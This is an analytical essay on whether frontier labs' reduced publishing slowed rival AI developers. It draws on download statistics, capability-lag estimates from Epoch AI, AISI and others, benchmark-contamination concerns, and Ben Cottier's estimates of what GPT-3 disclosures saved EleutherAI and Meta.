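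People who argue that withholding moved open research elsewhere often fail to distinguish published methods from open weights. OpenAI and Google cut back on publishing methods, but most of the evidence about influence concerns weights.

### Why a follower gives its work away

Liang Wenfeng explained why DeepSeek publishes its research in a July 2024 interview, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Two months earlier, his company had released a model called V2 and described how it had redesigned *attention*, the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The new design used only 5 to 13 per cent as much memory as the usual one. When the interviewer asked whether rivals would quickly copy it, Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that even OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up. DeepSeek's own moat, he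 said, was a team that had learned how to innovate. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing, and that doing so gave its researchers a sense of accomplishment and earned it respect. Asked whether DeepSeek would go closed later, as OpenAI and Mistral had, he said no.

Publishing must have had some downside for DeepSeek. Liang also said in the interview that "there are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost", and that a team had spent months getting the new attention design to work. By publishing, DeepSeek saved its rivals some of that effort.

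A follower may still gain from openness, because it has less to lose than a leader. The leader may already know what the follower has just discovered, and few customers will pay much for the second-best model, but people will at least try it if it is free. Thorbecke, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from April 2026, adds that free models weaken the advantage American companies hope to get from their enormous spending.

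Liang also roughly estimated that the best Chinese models needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, with a factor of two coming from model design and training and another factor of two from less efficient use of data. Most Chinese companies were copying the design of Meta's Llama, which he considered two generations behind the frontier in efficiency. He couldn't see inside the closed labs, so the fourfold figure is a guess. If he was roughly right, followers who relied on the best published design needed more compute because of what the frontier labs held back. DeepSeek's paper gave them a better design to copy, but only after DeepSeek had spent months finding it. Substitutes like this shorten the delay that withholding causes but don't remove it.

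### The American worry

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds open models, has made the most detailed case that the United States is losing out. In *Towards American Truly Open Models* (Interconnects, August 2025), he argues that the United States gained its lead by publishing research, as Google did with the Transformer. He says Chinese companies now follow this practice while American ones increasingly neglect it, and that many leading scientists in the United States have moved to labs that don't publish.

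Lambert thinks this hurts the field as well as the country. He writes that closed labs spend most of their resources on the next model, while outside researchers work on ideas that may take two, five or ten years to produce results. Those researchers need good models to experiment on. When reasoning models made it popular to train with rewards for answers a computer can check, outside researchers did most of this work on Alibaba's Qwen models, because those models were strong at mathematics and code. Lambert wanted at least one American lab to train open models with 10,000 or more top-end chips, and counted at least five Chinese labs whose open models matched or beat the best American one.

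In an interview with Turing Post, he said he doesn't believe open models will ever catch up with closed ones and considers that the wrong way to frame the question. His employer builds the kind of model he wants the country to fund, so he has a stake in the argument, but his claim about who supplies the field's models is easy to check against data.

In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard said that researchers in many industries would lose access to DeepMind's work because of its embargo. She runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that builds AI tools for scientists. She doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins, as readily under the new rules. AlphaFold is a poor example, since the reported embargo covered strategic papers on generative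 AI. She also thought Europe's smaller research communities could stand out by collaborating openly.

### What the numbers on influence show

China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33% in 2021 to 41% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. This fits the argument that open research moved elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that withholding caused the increase.

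Two data points aren't enough to tell whether China's share rose faster once American labs published less. The change is also small enough that, if each of the 100 places were an independent draw, a difference of eight or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The list always has 100 places, so when OpenAI and Google publish less, papers by others move up even if nobody reads them more. The list also covers all of AI, not just language models, and ends before DeepSeek published its reasoning method in January 2025.

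The evidence on recruits is no stronger. According to the AI Index chapter, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent drop in the latest year alone. The number had therefore fallen only about 45 per cent before that year, so about half of the total fall came well after the frontier labs stopped explaining their models. This timing suggests that something else, such as immigration policy, played a large part.

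Data on the use of open models show a much larger shift. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion against 723 million. China's share of new *derivatives*, the adapted versions that outsiders make, rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. Europe's share fell from a peak of 58 per cent to 4 per cent, so the opportunity Abildgaard saw has mostly gone to Chinese companies.

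Downloads are a loose measure of influence. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including automated software tests. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people counts only once. Small models also dominate the totals. Six Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models of six rival developers combined. However, Lambert and Brand found the same shift on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by the leading open models there rose from under 3 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months.

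The timing fits badly with the idea that missing papers caused this shift. After ChatGPT appeared, the most popular open models came first from Mistral in France and then from Meta. Chinese models took over in 2025, about two years after the GPT-4 report, when DeepSeek and Alibaba had released stronger models than Meta had. OpenAI's secrecy in 2023 also didn't reduce the supply of open weights, because the company had never released GPT-3's. Users don't seem to avoid American models when they can get them. Lambert and Brand compared each large model's downloads with a benchmark for its size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a model from Nvidia reached about 17 to 20 times their benchmarks, while DeepSeek's V3.2 fell well short of its own. The shift in downloads therefore mostly reflects who offered good open weights.

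A few individual cases are more informative about methods. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied the training setup from DeepSeek's V2 paper to his own models. Thorbecke reports that Cursor, an American company that sells coding tools, built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Meta's new AI team used the Chinese model Qwen, along with open models from Google and OpenAI, while training its next model, according to *Meta新AI模型传「闭源」 朱克伯格亲自指挥 训练工具包括通义千问* (2025), a Chinese-language summary of a Bloomberg report.

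### Followers that closed up

If followers publish mainly to get noticed, they should publish less once they no longer need the attention. Two of the largest suppliers of open weights have begun to publish less, though neither has done so consistently.

| Date | Developer | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | Closed |
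| April 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer (small) | Open |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Open |
| November 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed, with smaller open versions promised |

Meta's move away from open models began with Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. The model's poor reception forced a change of strategy, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, and Bloomberg's sources said that managers told some staff to stop discussing open source in public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for openness again in August 2026, in a 14-page essay against concentrating AI in a few hands. Two months later, Meta announced its most capable models to date in *Muse Wonder* (2026) but did not release their weights. Alexandr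 Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. He still expects open-source AI to dominate.

Alibaba's course is harder to follow. In April 2026, *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported that every top Qwen model since Qwen3-Max had stayed closed, and that Alibaba would keep releasing open models in "developer-friendly sizes". But that August, Business Standard listed Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. Alibaba may have reopened its best model over the summer, or the accounts may disagree. Also in August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to charge large commercial users of the next open-weight Qwen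 a share of their revenue. By November the flagship was closed, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), though The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported that smaller versions would follow soon.

Followers do not always wait until they reach the frontier to close their models. Meta said it had caught up with the frontier when it launched Muse Wonder, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, but it had closed Muse Spark six months earlier, while it was still rebuilding. Alibaba closed Qwen3-Max more than a year before Qwen4-Max, and even Qwen4-Max has mixed results. In Alibaba's own tests, it narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one set of coding problems, but on another it scored 48.5, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1.

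Money explains the pattern better, because a developer can profit from closing a model that isn't at the front as long as people will pay for it. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* (April 2026) argues that Chinese labs won attention with open models while theirs were worse than America's, then had to find revenue because they raise far less money than American labs. Alibaba aims for $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue within five years. Safety may also play a part. Alibaba added protections to Qwen4-Max after a series of incidents raised concerns about open-weight models and hacking, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer closed its weights to prevent misuse or to make a profit.

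Closing has drawbacks for a lab that relies on openness to attract staff. In March 2026 Junyang Lin, Qwen's technical leader, and three other key members of the team resigned as Alibaba reorganised its AI work to bring in more revenue, according to LeMagIT's *Alibaba change de stratégie IA et perd les têtes pensantes de Qwen*. Management blamed poor communication for Lin's departure, so it isn't clear that he left over openness.

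DeepSeek is the main exception, and it has needed less revenue because Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for it. Since early 2025 it has released all its models under a licence that lets companies run them for free. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on leaked minutes of a July 2026 meeting between Liang and investors, infers that DeepSeek's business income comes from customers who pay to use the models on its servers. Liang apparently gave a hypothetical figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for this year. He was also raising outside money and planning a stock market listing, but reportedly paused the funding round and postponed the listing after the leak. Shareholders who want a return may make it harder for him to keep his promise to stay open.

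DeepSeek could close its weights and still publish its methods. Closed weights would most hurt companies that adapt other people's models, but a follower that trains its own models would lose more if DeepSeek stopped publishing papers.

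## How far behind followers are, and whether the lag changed

If withheld papers slowed followers, they should take longer to match frontier models now than they did before 2023. *Capability lag* is the time between a frontier model reaching a score and a follower's model reaching it. For a given score *s*:

*lag(s)* = (date a follower first scored at least *s*) − (date a frontier lab first scored at least *s*)

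Estimates of the lag use release dates because outsiders can't test a model before then. The estimates depend heavily on the choice of test and on what counts as matching a score. For one recent Chinese model, published estimates range from two to eight months.

### A single score for each model

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing models. No single benchmark works for long, since a test that separated the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, and nobody runs every model on every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by estimating one number per model from its results on many benchmarks. The calculation resembles the scoring of exams in which candidates sit different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones.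 A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known results, using

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130. Other scores change as new results come in. OpenAI's o3 rose from about 144 to 147 between the October 2025 and May 2026 editions, although the model was the same, so only scores from the same edition can be safely compared.

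Epoch AI's May 2026 edition illustrates the definition. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0, on 7 August 2025. Kimi K2.5 fell short of that score in January 2026, as did GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with 149.9 on 7 April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April with 151.6, so the lag at a score of 150 was 256 days, or about eight and a half months.

But Kimi K2.6 also passed 151, a score that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached on 18 November 2025, so the lag at 151 was only 153 days. Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The 256-day lag is how long GPT-5 stayed ahead of open models, and the 153-day lag is how long before Kimi K2.6's release a closed model first outscored it. GLM-5.1 missed GPT-5's score by 0.06 points, and each model's score is uncertain by several points. Counting GLM-5.1 and GPT-5 as tied shortens the 256-day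 lag to 243 days.

### From a year to a few months

Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. In 2024 a team at Epoch AI led by Ben Cottier concluded that the best open model trailed closed models by about one year, TIME reported. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released that July, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models overall by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The researchers plotted the best scores over time for each group and averaged the time gap between the two lines across the range of scores. They treated an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not statistically significantly lower.

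The two studies overlap in time and use different methods, so they don't show that the lag fell from a year to three months. In the later study, an open model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, counting DeepSeek-V2's score of 125 as a match for GPT-4's 126. The lags at other score levels must therefore have been much shorter. There was no gap for about seven weeks in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That period ended when OpenAI released o1-mini.

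Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 index points. An 8-point gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, they recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

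That rule is generous, because an open model can lose 95 times in 100 and still count as level. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6 had a similar lag on the last day of the period, as Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score 191 days earlier, a little over six months. The apparent rise from three months to four also doesn't mean much, because four months is within the earlier confidence interval and the researchers had changed their method.

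Followers that keep their weights closed can be closer to the frontier. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in the same table when it came out in April 2026, 62 days after Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that score. Researchers most often measure open-weight followers, which may leave out the best-funded ones.

### One model, several lags

The measured lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, depends heavily on the test. According to the online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 2.2 months earlier, on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek said that V4 trailed the frontier by about three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about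 eight months behind on its own benchmarks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model, V4 Pro, on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated company network, where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when it was released.

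Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI tested, was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the network attack. AISI summarised its results as a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag matters to defenders because it is roughly how long they have to prepare before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed models.

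By October 2026 the lag may have grown again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on a cyber version of Epoch's index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, which may explain part of the difference between their figures. But AISI had warned that its July figure might not hold, because two closed models from April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, and open models had not yet matched them.

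### Whether public tests flatter followers

The owners of a private benchmark keep its questions secret, but anyone can download the questions in a public one. A developer can raise its model's score on a public benchmark without making the model much better at anything else. Test questions may end up in the training data, or the developer may train on many similar questions, or it may try many versions of the model and keep the one that scores best.

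Such practices shorten the measured lag only if followers gain more from them than leaders do. GPT-5.5 scores 8.2 points higher than GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later, a gain of about one point a month. At that pace, training that added three points to a follower's score and none to the leader's would shorten the measured lag by about three months.

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure this effect with 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. Its team, which includes Håvard Tveit Ihle, set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points. They measured the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open model doing so, which gave them about 110 lags. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The team suspects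 that open-model developers train to the test, fail to filter test questions out of their data, or both. Epoch AI says the figure from its own index may understate the true gap for a similar reason.

Training to the test may not explain all of the difference. The two sets of benchmarks also contain different kinds of task, and all three reasoning benchmarks are private. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models so that the questions stay secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. Some "private" tests are also less private for closed labs. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and questions from the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through closed labs' servers. The LessWrong team acknowledges that all of these problems would make the private gap look too large. The team also used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7,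 to make the initial judgements about which results to accept, and then overruled some of them.

The measured lag can depend on the tasks. WeirdML, a private benchmark run by Ihle, consists of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing code. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on several other benchmarks after 4.3 months, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 post, reports that R1 did not catch up on WeirdML. Even after an improved R1 and new models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, no open model had matched o1 there 11 months after o1-preview appeared. The post calls its conclusions tentative because they extrapolate from very little data.

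The private figure probably better reflects what followers can do on unfamiliar work, even if it is somewhat too high. Ihle's team thinks the gap in real use is even larger, because closed labs have more business customers to learn from and care less about benchmark scores, but calls this speculation.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these lags start from the day a lab releases a model, and frontier labs usually have a model for some time before that. A follower also holds its models for a while before releasing them, so the lag between the two labs' actual abilities is

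*true lag = measured lag + (months the leader held its model) − (months the follower held its model)*

OpenAI spent some of the seven months between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release on post-training and safety tests. If a follower took only two months to go from pretraining to release, the true lag would be five months longer than the measured one. The measured lag understates the true lag even more when a leading lab never releases its best model, because the comparison then uses a weaker model. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results, and it notes that leading closed labs sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It lists a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research as unreleased and gives it no score.

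Missing scores can also make the lag look longer. In October 2025 Epoch AI did not yet have enough results to score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2, two newer open models that were probably better than the best open model in its chart.

### Chinese and American models

Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. This is longer than the lag for open-weight models, partly because the best open models were American for a while. When the LessWrong team repeated their analysis with only Chinese models, they found a noticeably larger gap before July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, and almost the same gap as in the original analysis after that.

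Other comparisons use points or percentages, which can give a different impression. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding from October 2026 that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from 9 per cent in May. The benchmark was LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. A follower might take a few weeks or most of a year to close a two-point gap near the top of a test, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

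In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, 18 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, at 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected that the Chinese lag would grow from its current three to six months to as much as nine, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation. A week later, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. The 18-point gap and the three-month lag can both be right if the frontier has just jumped. Raschka measures the lag behind closed models that Kimi has already caught, which doesn't show how long Kimi will take to reach Fable 5.2.

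Researchers also disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The LessWrong team found that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since on both public and private benchmarks. In the tracker based on Artificial Analysis's index, the gap shrank from almost ten months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in mid-2026. AISI also found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025. Labs began publishing less detail about two years before January 2025, so neither the turning point that month nor the later narrowing coincides with that change.

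### GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 compared

The most important comparison is between followers' lag before and after frontier labs stopped explaining their models. Three OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. The table uses followers with downloadable weights because their dates and scores are easiest to check.

| Frontier model | What OpenAI explained | Follower | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Most of the recipe | Meta's OPT-175B (May 2022) | About 23 months, to a model of the same size |
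| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Almost nothing | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) or Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 14 to 16 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | Little about the method | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 4 months on several benchmarks |
| o1 (December 2024) | Little about the method | Updated DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) or Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 5 to 7 months on Epoch's index |

OpenAI disclosed much less after GPT-3, yet the lag became much shorter. People who think withholding slowed followers would predict the opposite, but the table can't rule out that the missing papers mattered.

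The only entry from before the change is the least certain. Epoch's index has no score for GPT-3, OPT-175B or BLOOM, another open model of about the same size, which came out in July 2022. So the 23 months measure how long it took someone to release the weights of a similar model, not how long it took to match a score. Companies that kept their weights private may have matched GPT-3 sooner. One uncertain figure from before 2023 isn't enough to tell whether the lag was already falling.

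Far more people were also trying to catch up by 2024. Few companies had a commercial reason to copy GPT-3 in 2020. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, investors and governments wanted models of their own, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and xAI all started in 2023. Experienced researchers moved to new companies too, including Mistral's founders, who came from Google DeepMind and Meta. These newcomers could read everything that frontier labs had published up to 2022, including work that had not yet been published when Meta's engineers began OPT.

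Followers also had much more compute than before. Meta used about 4.3 × 10²³ operations to train OPT-175B in 2022 and 8.1 × 10²³ for the largest Llama 2 in July 2023, which Cloutier and colleagues describe as the first open model to approach the frontier. A year later it used 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, about 47 times as much as for Llama 2 and nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. With that increase, Meta would probably have caught up faster whatever OpenAI had published.

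The three advances also differed in kind. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4 took nearly 70 times the training compute of GPT-3, so a follower copying it the same way first had to get the chips. OpenAI made o1 by adding a new kind of training to a pretrained model, and a follower that already had a good pretrained model could start on that training at once. So the lag may have been four months for o1-preview and 14 months for GPT-4 only because o1-preview was easier to copy.

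Extra money, people and chips may therefore have shortened the lag by more than reduced publication lengthened it. Researchers would then measure a shorter lag even though secrecy had delayed followers by months.

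## What disclosure was worth before 2023: copying GPT-3

Two groups set out to copy GPT-3 and documented their work, which gives some idea of how much time a published recipe used to save. Ben Cottier, who later led the Epoch AI study that found a one-year lag, used their projects to estimate how many weeks each kind of disclosure saved. He published the estimates in December 2022 in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts for Rethink Priorities, the think tank where he was a fellow. He did most of the work before ChatGPT came out, so the estimates describe the field just before the leading labs stopped explaining their models.

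### How Cottier made his estimates

Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models. He spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly reading public documents, and consulted about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. For each kind of information, he asked how much sooner or later a project would have finished if OpenAI had made a different choice about publishing it. His numbers are judgements, and he was 90 per cent confident that each range he gives contains the true value. He warns that many of the ranges span an order of magnitude, and that much of his analysis rests on argument and intuition.

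His estimate for training settings is a good example. Cottier's own hunch was that the search for good settings, which labs mostly run on small models, takes 35 per cent of a project's compute. A researcher at an industry lab told him it was perhaps 10 per cent, and he gave the researcher's answer three times as much weight as his own:

*(3 × 10 + 35) / 4 ≈ 16 per cent*

Cottier then halved the result, because a follower without GPT-3's settings could have started from another published model's settings. That left a saving of 8 per cent of the compute cost (range 1 to 20 per cent). He put the total compute cost of Meta's copy at about $6 million, so the saving was about $440,000 ($68,000 to $1.6 million). The estimate therefore depends on a hunch, an informal remark and a rough halving.

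### Two attempts at a copy

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, formed in July 2020 to build a public copy of GPT-3. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group first used chips that Google lent to researchers for free, but VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* reported that these would have needed at least two years to train a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also sold cloud computing, then offered the group better chips for free.

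In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explain that searching for the best settings at that size was impractical, so they used the same amount of text per training step as GPT-3. They chose a learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step) between those OpenAI had reported for two of its models. But they had changed the architecture, the data and the way the model splits text into tokens, so they thought the borrowed settings were almost certainly no longer the best.

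Some published details did not help EleutherAI. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-3 alternates between two kinds of attention layer, but EleutherAI used only the simpler kind because the mixture was harder to program. OpenAI had also named most of its data sources without releasing the text, so EleutherAI assembled its own collection, the Pile, from 22 sources. Black and colleagues called training data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor" in any comparison with GPT-3.

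Cottier counts GPT-NeoX-20B as a failed replication, since it performed significantly worse than GPT-3. The main obstacle was probably compute. EleutherAI trained on 96 chips that each managed about 117 trillion operations a second. At that speed, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations would have taken

*3.14 × 10²³ / (96 × 1.17 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁷ seconds,*

or nearly 11 months without a break. OpenAI could have published every line of its code without changing that.

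Meta had 992 newer chips. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, gave their largest model, OPT-175B, the same number of parameters as GPT-3 and largely followed its settings, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run. The model's prediction error still shot up repeatedly, and the team had to return to a saved copy and continue with a lower learning rate. They tried a different training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Lockwood, in *OPT 175B*, calculates that the machines were training for only 52 per cent of the time if the run lasted 63 days, or 59 per cent if it lasted 56.

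Meta published a 114-page logbook of these problems, and Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company wanted to help other researchers build on its work. The GPT-3 paper had little information of this kind, and Cottier's main estimates don't include its value.

OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on a few others. Cottier found it about 2 per cent less accurate on average across 14 tests, which only just met his definition of a successful copy. When readers objected that the model was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, Cottier replied that he had missed some evidence, and in January 2023 he added a note agreeing that it was very likely significantly worse overall. If OPT-175B doesn't count as a successful copy, GPT-3's followers took longer than the usual figure of 23 months to release an equally good model.

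### Adding up the weeks

| Information about GPT-3 | What OpenAI did | Effect on EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | Effect on Meta's OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings | Published | Saved 2 weeks (0 to 6) | No separate estimate in weeks |
| Training code | Withheld | Cost 2 months (1 to 6) | Cost 2 weeks (1 to 6) |
| Training data and the code to prepare it | Withheld | Cost 4 weeks (1 to 10) | No separate estimate |

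The two-week estimate for settings comes from Cottier's detailed discussion, while the summary by Rethink Priorities gives one month, with a range of zero to three months. The difference is small compared with the ranges.

EleutherAI worked on GPT-NeoX-20B for about 14 months, from December 2020 to February 2022. Lacking OpenAI's code and data added about three months, or a fifth of the project, so with them it might have finished in 11 months. If it had also lacked OpenAI's settings, it might have needed 14 and a half months. Adding the low ends of the ranges for code and data gives a delay of five weeks, and adding the high ends gives eight months.

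Three months is probably too high, because the two delays overlap. Some volunteers could collect data while others wrote code. EleutherAI's paper on the Pile also dates from the end of 2020, about when work on the GPT-NeoX code began, so much of the data work came before the 14 months started. EleutherAI also reported months of hardware shipping delays caused by the chip shortage. If the code had been ready two months earlier, the volunteers might have just waited longer for the chips.

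Withheld code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as it delayed Meta. Meta had engineers experienced in large training runs, who could write in days code that a newcomer might need weeks to get right. EleutherAI's members also had other jobs. The Decoder quotes the group as calling this its biggest blocker, because most contributors could not do cutting-edge research on top of a 40-hour week.

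The two losses were similar as a share of each project, though. Two weeks is about 18 per cent of the roughly 11 weeks that Meta's logbook covers, and two months is about 14 per cent of EleutherAI's project. Given how wide the ranges are, Cottier's figures show that a weak team loses more months, but not that it loses a larger share of its time.

Even published code would not have removed the delay entirely. One researcher told Cottier that every company has a somewhat different hardware setup and has to design its training around it.

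### What mattered most

The strongest followers needed published training code least. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that code published a year or more late would speed up the top developers' next models by no more than a month, because they already had their own code. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared.

In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) thinks that what Google and DeepMind lacked was the knowledge that a model as large as GPT-3 would be worth building. He guesses that learning of GPT-3's existence sped up their work by about six months (range 1 to 18). He couldn't tell how much of this came from the GPT-3 paper, from inside knowledge or from the excitement after people began posting GPT-3's answers on Twitter. One DeepMind researcher told him that the company had already begun scaling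 up its models, but GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

Rivals kept getting this kind of information after 2022, since the GPT-4 report included test results.

Cottier ranked implementation details (the architecture, settings and training process) above code, data and weights. His figures for EleutherAI seem to conflict with this, since code was worth two months and settings only two weeks. But the ranking reflects what developers released and when. All nine of the developers he studied published implementation details. Five of the nine didn't release their training code, only EleutherAI released its full dataset, and openly available weights for a model like GPT-3 arrived about two years late, when the leading labs already had better models. Late code and weights therefore did little to speed up new models, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's code would have been worth little if it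 had come out with the GPT-3 paper.

Followers also found a substitute for the missing code. The chipmaker Nvidia released a training library called Megatron-LM, and both EleutherAI and Meta used parts of it. Sid Black, who did much of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, found it frustrating to extend but was glad to have it. Cottier's figure of two months is therefore the time EleutherAI lost even with Nvidia's library, and a follower without one would have lost more.

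A good idea can be worth far more than any of these items. Cottier calculated that a developer who followed DeepMind's Chinchilla result, published in March 2022, could match GPT-3's predicted error with 15 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens and 1.05 × 10²³ operations. That is a compute saving of about 67 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for knowing GPT-3's settings. Meta's run had ended nearly three months before DeepMind's paper appeared, and by copying GPT-3 closely, Meta had also copied its inefficient balance between model size and data. EleutherAI got the balance right by luck. It let its run continue to 400 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, because the model was still improving.

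Cottier's small figures for settings apply to a model whose main ideas were already public. OpenAI withheld the same kinds of detail about GPT-4. If GPT-4 was only a larger version of a familiar design, a capable follower might have lost a few weeks and a modest share of its compute. If the withheld details included something as valuable as the Chinchilla result, the loss could have been several times larger.

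### How his forecasts turned out

Cottier was 70 per cent confident that the top three developers, which he took to be Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed on average. They did, starting with the GPT-4 report three months later. OpenAI has since released some open-weight models and its prediction-error figures, but it still explains much less about its best models than it did about GPT-3.

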